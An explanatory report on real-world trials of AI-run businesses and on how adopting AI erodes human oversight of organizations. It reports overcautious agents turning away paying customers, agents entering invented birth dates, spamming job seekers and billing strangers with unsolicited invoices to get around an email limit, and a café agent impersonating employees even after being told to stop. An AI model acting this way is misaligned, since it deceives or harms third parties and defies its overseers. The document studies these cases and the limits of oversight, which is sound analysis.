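Astra came first because it did the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service on the businesses' behalf, and asked for human help 21 times. It also read the 24-hour rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, which Andon Labs attributed more to pessimism than to data. The calculation was correct in one sense, since leaving the $1,000 in the bank would have produced a better return than any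 of the fifteen businesses did.

The five Astra businesses also seem to have shared an error. They had different names and products, but the same excessive caution kept all of them from selling anything. Five new businesses run by five different people might also have sold nothing in three days, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Fable came closer to running real businesses. Its best sellers were same-day printed funeral programs ($338) and energy-code reports that builders need for permits ($316). Since its businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, they must have spent about $1,711. On average, they spent $156 per sale and took in $63. Faisal reports that all the sales came through Google ads, and that 1.7% of clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for typical human-run businesses. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in roughly $1,640, nearly covering the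 spending, if the extra orders had cost nothing to fill.

The published losses leave out the cost of running the AI models, which Andon Labs did not disclose, and any damage to a business's reputation. Neon completed more tasks by itself than the other models, but it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date.

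### Spam, invoices and the cost of computing

Another company's trials show how large the missing computing costs can be. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an AI agent spent 24 hours trying to expand GutCheck, an existing iPhone app. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. The trial lost $447, but only about $100 of that came out of the agent's accounts.

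In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer, and instructions to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. They made no money, and together spent about $360 on purchases and around $2,800 on computing, or $400 per agent. Adding the same computing bill to each of the fifteen businesses in the Andon Labs test would have raised their average loss from $183 to about $580.

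The agents chose plausible services but struggled to find customers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sold audits of public software projects, Grok 4.5 rewrote résumés, and GPT 5.6 Sol offered to repair web pages that failed to attract buyers. Together the seven businesses got 76 paid ad views and 11 genuine visitors, so almost nobody had the chance to judge their services.

Some of the agents responded with spam, sending 2,797 emails in all. Grok collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from an online forum, and one recipient complained publicly of getting about three messages a day. When Qwen reached its email limit, it sent invoices instead, because the payment service would email them to the recipients. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and canceled the invoices. Other agents did very little, and one put itself to sleep for more than 40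 hours in a row.

A human founder who sent those invoices could face lawsuits and lose access to banking. The Andon Labs test banned unsolicited messages, which may be one reason its businesses behaved better. The newer models may also be better at finding customers, but the two tests differ too much to separate the effect of the models from that of the rules.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

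Trials with physical premises have lasted longer. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco that sells candles, snacks and books. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the company gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and large unnecessary orders. It predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

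Andon Labs put Mona, a Gemini-based agent, in charge of a Stockholm café where people make and serve the coffee. The café opened in mid-April with a budget of $21,000, according to Futurism. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that by May it had sold more than $5,700 of food and drink but had less than $5,000 of the budget left. New cafés usually spend heavily at first, so this doesn't prove that the business would fail.

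But some of Mona's spending was wasteful. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a shelf where the baristas displayed odd purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 gloves. Mona also wrote to the alcohol licensing office under an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name.

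Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs describes these businesses as having no human decision-makers. But Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so an AI's bad decision can't cost them their wages. The company calls the café a controlled test, not a commercial venture. The AI makes most of the decisions, but Andon Labs bears the losses and doesn't need the profits, so the AI has more room for mistakes than it would in a café that depended on its sales.

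### Simulated profits and purchased companies

AI agents perform much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. It has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, set prices, and handle late deliveries, dishonest offers and refund demands. As of September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The best score had been rising by about $822 a month.

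GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model that earned the most in the simulation, sold nothing in the real test. The simulated machine already stands on a street where people buy snacks, but the real businesses had to find something strangers wanted and persuade them to pay for it. Managing a working business may be considerably easier for current AI than starting one.

Runs of the same model also produced different results in the simulation. Andon Labs reports a spread of $1,074 around GPT-6 Astra's average and $2,094 around Claude Opus 5's, or about 7% and 19% of those averages. Small differences early in a simulated year can lead to different suppliers and prices later. A chain of shops run by one model might therefore vary more than the theory of exact copying implies, though probably less than a chain with a different human manager in every shop.

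Skyfall AI, a San Francisco company founded by former Microsoft AI researchers, has tried AI management on businesses that already had customers. In November 2026 it launched Steve, a network of AI agents that it sells as a way to run digital businesses, and reported results from three small ones it had bought. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that monthly revenue rose by 127.7% at one business. At another it was still 3% below its level at purchase, although Skyfall says that revenue there has stabilized after five years of decline. Steve had been running the third for only a week.

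The first result is the best from any of these trials, but Skyfall reported it while launching the product and does not name the businesses. Revenue can double from a very low level, and it can rise through advertising that costs more than it earns. Skyfall measured the growth over a quarter but says only that Steve had been running the business for over two months, so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over.

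It is also unclear whether these businesses are AI-run. A human owner sets their direction and makes the critical decisions. Steve either carries out a proposed action, carries it out and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, an owner might allow automatic refunds of up to $30 and approve larger ones personally. If owners use these powers, the businesses are human-governed, and their success would show that people can stay in charge without slowing everything down.

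Steve also provides some evidence on inertia. During a website update, two agents kept handing a task back and forth because neither took responsibility and one lacked the necessary access, a problem that human departments also have. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes. It also revises the model it uses to predict how customers and costs will respond. This goes beyond the fixed software that *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* describes, but Steve has not yet been shown to invent new kinds of business.

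### Short trials and no human founders

None of these trials compared the AI with people who started the same business with the same money. This matters most for the shortest trials, because few human founders with $1,000 would make a profit in 77 hours either. The closest thing to a comparison is a game in which players run a simulated amusement park. Late in 2025, Skyfall found that humans did several times better at it than leading AI agents. AI agents have improved so quickly in the vending simulation that this result may already be out of date.

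The Andon Labs test also included too few businesses to rule out occasional success. If each of the fifteen had an independent 18% chance of making a profit, there would still be about a 5% chance that none would (0.82^15 ≈ 0.05). Businesses run by the same model probably share some weaknesses, which makes fifteen failures weaker evidence than if they were independent.

AI-run businesses are so cheap to start that occasional success could be enough to matter. The average loss was $183, plus computing costs. At $600 per attempt including computing, 100 attempts would cost $60,000. If one attempt produced a good business, its owner could copy the AI manager exactly and try the formula in other cities or with similar products. AI-run organizations as a group could then keep growing even if most of them failed. Their growth would be limited because 100 copies of a funeral-program business would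 compete for the same families, and human founders could imitate the formula too.

The trials also didn't test whether human authority is a handicap. That would require comparing an AI that works alone with the same AI under a human manager. A manager could have corrected several of the reported mistakes in minutes, by accepting the customers Astra turned away, canceling the order for 6,000 napkins or stopping the invoices. At the level of ability these trials measured, a person with the power to overrule the AI would probably have earned the businesses money.

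## How human-governed organizations adopt AI, and what control people keep

A human-governed organization can buy the same AI models that ran the experimental shops and websites, and an established one already has the customers those businesses struggled to find. Whether it adapts in time depends on how soon it starts using AI and how soon AI improves its products or services. An organization can also adapt by letting AI take over its management, so adapting quickly doesn't ensure that people stay in charge.

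### How many organizations use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. In the survey period that ended on May 3, 2026, 19.8% of firms said they did, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and below 20% among those with four or fewer. Use had grown since December among firms with 20 or more employees, but not significantly among smaller ones. Dror Poleg's chart of the same survey shows a similar range in early August, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest.

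Other surveys give much higher figures. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three of them.

| What the survey counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% | December 2025 |
| Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | 41% | November 2025 |
| Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% | November 2025 |

The gap comes mostly from what each survey counts. A bank with 20,000 staff counts once in the first row and 20,000 times in the third, even if only its marketing department uses AI. Small firms therefore have much more weight in the first row. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only 27% of workers, while firms with at least 250 make up 0.9% and employ 56%. AI use is also often light. Among executives in the third row's survey, the largest group (35%) used AI for no more than an hour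 a week.

Allen also cites studies in which younger firms were active users of AI, which fits the evidence that young firms do better when a technology changes how people work. But young firms are mostly small, and the published figures don't separate the effect of age from the effect of size.

Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analyzed answers from about 117,000 businesses to extra questions in the Census survey. Of the firms using AI, 57% had it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks. Of the firms where AI did replace tasks, 71% said it had replaced only a few. The paper also reports that AI had reduced employment at only 2% of firms. Only about one business in ten answered the survey, and those that did may differ from the rest.

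These surveys measure whether firms use AI, but not how much authority they give it. A lender counts as an AI user whether its AI summarizes loan applications or approves them, so a rising adoption rate could mean that human-governed firms are catching up with AI-run ones or that they are becoming AI-run themselves. For now, the narrow ways firms use AI suggest that they are catching up.

### Why AI can lower productivity at first

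Adopting AI can lower an organization's productivity before raising it. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied US manufacturers using two surveys, covering 2017 and 2021, that they designed with the Census Bureau. A plant that scored one standard deviation higher on their index of AI use produced 1.33% less from the same inputs than an otherwise similar plant. When they used an outside influence on adoption to separate cause from effect, they estimated a loss of about 44%. They apply the larger figure only to businesses on the margin of adopting AI, not to digitally advanced ones that were ready for it. Both methods found a loss, but the estimates are so far apart that its size is less certain than its direction.

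The losses reflect real disruption at the plants that adopted AI, which built up more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Later, the early adopters that had survived grew faster than other plants. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labor productivity between 2017 and 2021. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because a graph of productivity dips before rising above its old level.

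The dip affects competition even after productivity has recovered. If productivity drops by *L* percent and then grows *g* points a year faster than it otherwise would have, it returns to its old path after about *L*/*g* years, but the firm needs about 2*L*/*g* years to make up the lost output. Suppose the drop is 4% and the extra growth is one point a year. Productivity then returns to its old path after about four years, and the firm makes up the lost output after about eight. A lender with thin profits might not last that long, even if its investment in AI was sound.

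Older plants suffered most of the initial loss. About half of it was associated with these plants abandoning structured management practices, the routines for tracking production and dealing with problems that had previously made them more productive. Structural inertia theory predicts this kind of damage when an organization changes its core.

These results may exaggerate the difficulty for firms adopting AI today. They cover plants that used AI for tasks such as forecasting and inspecting products before chatbots became common, whereas a lender can install a language model without rearranging a factory. McElheran and colleagues also found much higher labor productivity at plants that used no AI themselves but belonged to firms that did, so losses at one plant can overstate the loss to the whole firm. But the growth figures leave out plants that closed during the dip, so they may make adoption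 look more successful than it was.

### Faster coding and slower releases

Software companies record each step of their work, so researchers can see where the gains from AI stall. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept growing with practice. The company reached its target after ten months.

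Few companies are as well placed to adopt AI as this one, which let its engineers use as much of it as they liked. But it gained most in code projects started since 2022 and hardly at all in older ones. The same engineers, using the same AI, adapted much faster when their work had to fit with less existing code.

Human reviewers couldn't keep up. Each had about twice as many pull requests to check, and more of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Within months, automated reviewers covered more of the code than people did. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes later, so the reduced human review did no visible harm. But the company's measure of success counted only accepted pull requests, so it would have been the same if no person had reviewed any of them.

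In a broader study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They found that much of the extra code never becomes a product. Developers using all the current kinds of AI tools saved 180% more batches of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains at later stages to steps people still perform, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases.

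They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and the human work that follows it, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If both matter equally, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, a single step of production looks like this:

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the amount of code, *H* is the amount of human work that follows, and both start at 1. Raising *A* to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output by only 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by 26%. If the firm also doubles *H*, by hiring more reviewers or letting AI do some of their work, output rises by 127%.

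Once AI writes most of the code, a firm gains far more by speeding up the steps people still do than by buying a better coding model. This larger gain gives the firm a strong reason to automate those steps too, and it is some of the best evidence that human involvement can slow an organization down. But most of this involvement is labor rather than control. A firm could automate testing and still let a person decide what to release.

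Customers are also a bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues studied four large app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. An AI-run software company could remove every human step from production and still face the same limit.

AI companies are further along in adopting AI than most organizations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much AI agents speed up the company's own research. In October, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

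Even a high success rate on single tasks leaves a lot for people to do, because projects contain many tasks. If agents have a 46% chance of completing each of a project's five tasks, they finish the whole project without help about 2% of the time (0.46^5). In March, when the chance was 23% per task, they would have done so 0.06% of the time. That is a thirtyfold improvement in seven months, but a person would still have to help with 98% of such projects. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still regards people as central to AI development.

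### Handing over tasks, then management, then strategy

A firm slowed down by a step that people do can hire more people, accept the delay, or let AI do that step too. If it keeps choosing AI, it may survive by becoming AI-run. The software company shows how this conversion could begin without anyone intending it. Management asked for more output, and as a result machines took over much of the checking.

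Organizations can hand tasks to AI more easily than they can hand over management, which consists of dividing up work, coordinating people, monitoring results and settling disputes. *Skill Deprioritization*, a study of 1,820 listed US companies, used job advertisements to track demand for these skills in the year after ChatGPT's release. It compared companies whose work was more exposed to generative AI with those less exposed. Demand fell by 23% for skills in dividing up tasks and by 21.3% for coordination skills. It also fell for monitoring and for handling everyday operational problems, and the declines grew after the release of the more capable GPT-4.

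Demand held up better for skills in assigning people to tasks, designing incentives and resolving conflicts. These skills involve more authority than coordination does, since a person who assigns staff or settles a dispute must make decisions that others accept. So firms seem to have expected AI to take over the administrative part of management first.

Job advertisements show what firms expected, though, not whether AI was already doing the work. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, when rising interest rates were also making many technology companies cut back on hiring. If companies exposed to AI were also more exposed to interest rates, some of the decline attributed to AI in the comparison would be due to interest rates.

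Cutting back on junior staff can make conversion hard to undo. Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, model firms in which juniors become seniors by doing the work. Next year's number of seniors is

*S*′ = (1 − *d*ₛ)*S* + (1 − *d*ⱼ)*qJ*,

where *S* and *J* are this year's seniors and juniors, *d*ₛ and *d*ⱼ are the shares of each who leave, and *q* is the share of juniors who learn enough to be promoted.

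Suppose a lender has 100 senior loan officers and 50 juniors. Each year, 10% of the seniors and 20% of the juniors leave, and 25% of the remaining juniors become seniors. That adds 10 seniors a year, enough to replace those who leave. If AI takes over the juniors' work and the lender employs no juniors for two years, it will have 81 seniors. To get back to 100 a year later, it would need about 136 juniors and enough suitable work to train them on.

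In Friebel and colleagues' model, firms eventually hire juniors again, and a firm with more juniors than seniors keeps that shape unless AI also speeds up learning. But the model assumes that firms still want seniors. A lender that expects AI to replace its seniors too has no reason to train juniors to succeed them, and after a decade it may employ nobody who could take lending decisions back from the AI. In this way, the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could make a reversible choice permanent.

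Firms can start using AI in strategy before they use it in other functions. The Census survey found that 45% of firms using AI already use it in strategy and business development, more than use it in IT. Most of them probably use it for market research or to draft plans. But the AI's advice can turn into control without any formal change in who decides. If a lender's directors have accepted the AI's last thirty recommendations and couldn't explain what would make them reject the next one, the AI is in effect choosing the strategy.

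Directors may also feel they have little choice about adopting AI. Ziekenoppasser-Powell (2026), in *Adopt or Be Undercut*, argues that directors' duty to run a company efficiently, together with rivals' falling costs, will make AI adoption a minimum standard. This argument supports using AI but does not justify giving up the power to overrule it.

The companies that build AI may have gone furthest in adopting it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading 26% of the company's research and development work by August 2026. "Leading" means that the AI completes most of a task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, says the company has reached the stage where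 people step in only for exceptions. At the next stage, Claude would start most of the agents itself. Anthropic is still human-governed, since people set its aims and approve the work, but approval can give them very little control when they don't understand what they are approving.

### What each layer can observe, veto and reverse

People have control over a decision if they can find out about it, stop it, or undo it. Conversion weakens these powers at different rates in different parts of an organization. The table shows roughly what would remain of them at a lender whose AI makes most decisions but whose legal structure hasn't changed.

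| Layer | Can observe | Can veto | Can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | Cases the AI refers to them | Those cases | A loan, until the lender pays it out |
| Managers | Samples of decisions, and totals | A new lending policy | A policy, if the old one still works |
| Board | Summaries, accounts and audits | Budgets and major deals | The choice of AI, if it has an alternative |
| Owners | Profits, dividends and public reports | Directors, by voting | Their own investment, by selling it |

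Workers are the first to lose sight of decisions, because they stop doing the work. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote of programming, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." They also cite a randomized experiment in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well than those who didn't, and weren't significantly faster on average. Workers also lose an informal veto, the ability to refuse. A lender has to negotiate if 200 loan officers stop work because they consider a policy unfair, but not if only 10 remain and the AI can handle their cases.

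Managers can make up for some of this by checking samples, but only if they recognize a bad decision when they see one. If an error affects a share *p* of decisions, a reviewer recognizes it with probability *r*, and people check *n* decisions at random, the chance of catching it at least once is

1 − (1 − *pr*)^*n*.

The lender that checks 400 of its 40,000 monthly applications has a 98% chance of catching an error within the month if the error affects 1% of applications and reviewers always recognize it. If reviewers are so out of practice that they recognize it only one time in ten, the chance falls to 33%. They would have to check 4,000 applications to get back to 98%, which at 15 minutes each takes 1,000 hours instead of 100. A decline in skill therefore makes human oversight more expensive and adds to the pressure to drop it.

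The board has much stronger legal powers than the managers but less information. It can replace the AI, just as it can now replace a chief executive. To use that power well, it needs a source of information other than the AI, such as an outside auditor or staff who can rework decisions. Regulators once provided part of this check at banks by expecting them to document and test their models. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that the 2026 revision of the US guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly.

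Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI companies. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without using AI. Together they must understand every key part, but they don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry knows. If they fail, the work stops until they can pass, and a unit that fails repeatedly has its right to release anything suspended. A lender could apply the same test by asking its credit committee why the AI had begun to refuse loans to restaurants.

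The audits remain a proposal. An older experiment cited by Bodkin and colleagues suggests they could help, because people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more carefully. But the audits also take time. A company that stops work whenever its staff don't understand it will fall behind one that doesn't stop, unless avoiding mistakes saves enough to make up for the delay. Because the auditors check only a sample, a company whose staff usually pass may lose little time.

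Owners are in the weakest position to observe and reverse individual decisions, as they already were before AI. Few bank shareholders today could say how their bank sets interest rates. They rely on directors, auditors, financial analysts and journalists to notice problems and make them public. If AI takes over most of these jobs as well, owners may keep all their current legal rights but not learn about problems until the dividends stop.

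### Whether ownership keeps people in control

Some people, including, by Mowshowitz's account, Tyler Cowen, think these legal rights are enough. On this view, owners only need to know whether they like the results, not how an AI runs the company. An AI manager should be easier to dismiss than a human, because it has no contract to pay out and no friends on the board. The owners can also test its replacement on last year's decisions before switching, and they can hire a second AI, from a different supplier, to audit the first. Customers can leave a lender they dislike, and voters can change the laws it operates under.

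The other side replies that AI may remove the conditions these powers depend on. Owners can tell from the accounts whether an AI makes money, but not whether it does so in ways they would accept. Replacing it helps only if a better one is available, and a new model may behave much like the old one if the leading models share training methods and blind spots. Kulveit and colleagues argue that customers and voters lose much of their leverage once nobody needs their work.

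Beren Millidge (2025), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, argues that people could lose control even if AI systems respected their property. Millidge compares human owners with the landed nobility, who lost power to people who were better at running the new industrial economy. The comparison is useful because it shows that an owning class can keep its property and still lose its influence. But the nobility's decline took generations, many nobles stayed rich, and their successors were also human, so the comparison doesn't show that an owning class will lose its influence quickly.

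Owners who keep control may not use it for everyone else's benefit. Suppose the lender's AI increases profits by persuading legislators to abolish the right to appeal to a person. The lender's shareholders can see this and could forbid it, but they may welcome it. Borrowers would then have lost some control even though the shareholders kept theirs. So even if owners can direct AI-run companies, that answers only part of the worry about gradual disempowerment.

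The current evidence is mixed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed less and the share of changes they had to undo didn't rise, which suggests that firms can give up some direct oversight without losing control of the results. But the study covered only ten months, and developers undo only the mistakes they notice. The statements from AI researchers suggest that people's understanding is already declining in places where the legal chain of command hasn't changed. Nobody has yet seen the owners of a large AI-run company try to change its direction against the advice of its AI, which would be the decisive case.

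Limiting AI to tasks may not keep it from governing, because many decisions in organizations lie somewhere between the two. Approving one loan is a task, but an AI that approves 40,000 a month helps to decide which towns get new businesses. If it also sets the interest rates and divides the budget, it is governing the lender.

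## How long displacement takes: a model and three historical cases

Human-governed organizations adapt fast enough if they catch up with AI-run rivals before those rivals take most of the market. A simple model can compare these two times in years. The values below are only illustrations, because trials of AI-run businesses have so far been too short and too small to show how fast they would grow.

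### Competition alone

Let *p* be the AI-run share of a market's sales, and let *s* be the difference between the yearly growth rates of AI-run and human-governed organizations. If AI-run lenders grow by 25% a year and the others by 5%, *s* is 0.2 (treating growth as continuous). The share then changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = *s* · *p*(1 − *p*).

Change is slow at first because few AI-run organizations exist to do the growing, and slow at the end because few customers remain for them to win. The ratio of AI-run to human-governed sales, however, grows at the steady rate *s*. It is 1/99 when the AI-run share is 1%, and 1 when the share is 50%, so it has to grow 99-fold to get from one to the other. That takes

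ln(99)/*s* ≈ 4.6/*s* years,

or 23 years if *s* is 0.2 and 4.6 years if *s* is 1. Just over half of that time passes before the share reaches 10%, so a market can look stable for most of the period in which human-governed organizations could still respond.

### Conversion

If a fraction *c* of the remaining human-governed organizations also become AI-run each year, the equation becomes

d*p*/d*t* = (1 − *p*)(*s* · *p* + *c*).

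| Growth advantage *s* | Yearly conversion *c* | Years for the AI-run share to go from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none | 23 |
| 0.2 | 1% | 14 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 7 |
| none | 5% | 14 |
| 1 | none | 4.6 |
| 1 | 5% | 2.8 |

With these numbers, a 5% conversion rate with no competition brings the AI-run share to half sooner than a 20-point growth advantage does, because conversion doesn't depend on AI-run organizations already being numerous. When they hold 1% of the market, competition moves about 0.2% of the market to them in a year, and conversion moves 5%. In the seven-year case, slightly more than half of the AI-run gain comes from conversion. The rest comes from growth, much of it by organizations that had converted earlier.

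### Adaptation

Suppose instead that no organization converts, but the human-governed ones learn to use AI well enough to shrink their rivals' advantage to *s* · e^(−*at*) after *t* years. The advantage then halves every ln(2)/*a* years. Its total over all future years is *s*/*a*, and the AI-run share can reach half only if this total exceeds ln(99). The share therefore stays below half permanently if *a* is greater than *s*/ln(99).

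For *s* = 0.2, the gap must halve at least every 16 years, and for *s* = 1, at least every 3.2 years. In general, human-governed organizations have to halve the gap within about 70% of the time displacement would take if they did nothing.

| Initial growth advantage *s* | Gap halves every | AI-run share passes half after | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 years | never | 15% |
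| 0.2 | 20 years | 46 years | 76% |
| 1 | 2 years | never | 15% |
| 1 | 5 years | 7 years | 93% |

A lender that needs four years to rebuild its business, and halves the gap by doing so, would easily keep up in the slower market but fail in the faster one. Lenders that start late also have to adapt faster. If human-governed lenders begin to adapt only when their rivals hold 10% of the market, they have to halve the gap every 7.6 years instead of every 16.

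Adaptation keeps people in charge of most of the market only if human-governed organizations rarely convert to AI control. If 5% of them convert each year, AI-run organizations will hold more than half the market after 14 years, even if the remaining human-governed organizations are just as competitive.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats a market as uniform, although some customers may never switch and the law may reserve some decisions for people. It also assumes that nobody takes authority back from an AI after handing it over. Most importantly, it assumes that *s* is constant or declines smoothly. In practice, *s* could be negative while AI-run organizations are rare and distrusted, and could rise as they become common.

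Past displacements give some idea of how large *s* and *c* can be, and of what changes them.

### Hand-loom weavers and falling wages

Spinning mills made yarn so cheap in the late 18th century that Britain needed far more hand-loom weavers, until machines took over weaving too. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, reproduce figures showing that the number of hand-loom weavers in the cotton industry rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. Weavers' wages also rose, and Robert Allen (2016), in *Technological Change, Marxist Contradictions and Institutional Revolutions*, argues that those high wages drove inventors to mechanize weaving. Human code reviewers may now be in a similar position, because AI has made code cheap to produce and left reviewers in short supply.

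The power loom took decades to become a serious competitor to the hand-loom. In the first decade of the 19th century it was hardly faster, but by the mid-1820s it was up to 7.5 times as fast. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 in 1833. If every hand-loom weaver had one loom, power looms rose from 1% of all looms to 6% and then 32%. Their number relative to hand-looms grew at a rate of about 0.19 a year, close to the slower value of *s* in the model.

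Power looms' share of cloth output must have grown faster than that, because each loom was also improving. If a power loom did the work of three hand-looms in 1833, power looms wove 58% of the cloth. If it did the work of 7.5, they wove 78%. Hand-loom weavers had therefore probably lost most of the market by then, though they still outnumbered factory weavers by 213,000 to 75,000. Some estimates of the number of hand-loom weavers are even higher.

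The number of hand-loom weavers then fell to 135,000 in 1839, 40,000 in 1850 and 3,000 in 1862. They lasted so long mainly because they accepted less and less pay. Their average weekly earnings dropped from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. At 75 pence, a weaver could match a machine that cut the labor cost of cloth by two-thirds. Weavers also seem to have worked longer hours as pay fell, which would have made their cloth cheaper still.

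Low pay also slowed the spread of the machines. *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history of the period, says that hand weaving was so cheap during Britain's long wars that most manufacturers saw little reason to risk capital on costly and unpopular equipment. The same book denies that machinery caused the weavers' distress in those years, and the loom counts support that view. By 1820, earnings had already fallen by more than half, while power looms were still only about 6% of the total. Too many people had taken up weaving because it was easy to learn and needed little money to start. Machines did more of the damage later, by pushing down the price of cloth.

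Many weavers also had no better work to move to. Cotton factories in Lancashire hired few people until the 1820s, and some weavers disliked factory discipline enough to refuse better-paid work. Others wove small batches or fabrics that changed quickly with fashion, and around 1840 it still seemed doubtful that machines would ever do this work. According to Cottontown, a local history site, mill owners who had installed power looms still gave work to hand-loom weavers, but laid them off first when trade was bad. Robert Allen reports that hand weaving in India and the Middle East, where wages were lower, could still compete with imported British cloth in the early 20th century.

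The weavers who survived on these terms lost much of their independence. In the good years before 1800, a weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings in a four-day week. By the 1830s, many worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for far less.

### Telephone operators and a system built around them

Almon Strowger invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. AT&T, which provided most US telephone service, didn't introduce dial telephones until November 1919, and it replaced its last local operators in June 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) investigates why automation took almost 90 years at a company that had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and had been testing automatic switches since the early 1900s.

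AT&T had good reasons to adopt automatic switching quickly. A network of *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers can make more than a billion. As cities grew, the company needed more operators per subscriber. By the 1920s it was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up over half of its workforce. Its engineers expected automatic switching to reduce its need for operators by 70% to 80%.

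But AT&T had designed almost everything else on the assumption that an operator would answer. Callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, and nobody could dial a name on a telephone that had only digits. AT&T printed letters next to the digits so that callers could dial the first letters of the exchange's name. It also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire or rebuild exchanges, hire mechanics, and find new ways to time calls, write bills and help people who were having trouble. It used newspapers, radio and announcements in movie theaters to teach the public to dial.

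Feigenbaum and Gross use a model to show how such connections can block a good machine. A company carries out several activities, such as billing and customer service. Each has a task of its own and also depends on a shared task, in this case switching calls. The cost of an activity is

*g* = 1 − ½*α*(*γ*₀ + *γ*₁) − *βm*.

Here *γ*₀ is 1 if a machine does the shared task and 0 if a person does, and *γ*₁ is defined the same way for the activity's own task. Automating both saves *α*. If the two tasks use the same method, *m* is 1 and the company saves a further *β*; otherwise *m* is 0.

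If *α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2, the activity costs 0.80 when people do both tasks, 0.85 when a machine does only the switching, and 0.50 when machines do both. Automating the switching alone therefore raises costs, even though the machine is better at switching than the operators are. This happens whenever *β* is greater than half of *α*. The company has to automate both tasks or neither, and automating both requires a large investment.

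AT&T needed decades to spread dial service even after it had worked out how to make the change. Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The Depression and the Second World War slowed this only briefly. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute most of the remaining delay to the size of towns. A town with 2,000 subscribers has about one five-hundredth as many possible connections as a city with 45,000, so an automatic switch saves much less there. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their data had at least some dial service, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

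Between 1930 and 1940, the share of service that still used operators fell from 68% to 40%, so about 5% of what remained converted each year, which is the value of *c* used above. But AT&T converted a technology, not its management, and it faced little competition. Small independent companies had adopted Strowger's switch earlier but didn't overtake AT&T, which bought up independents and refused to connect its customers to networks it didn't own.

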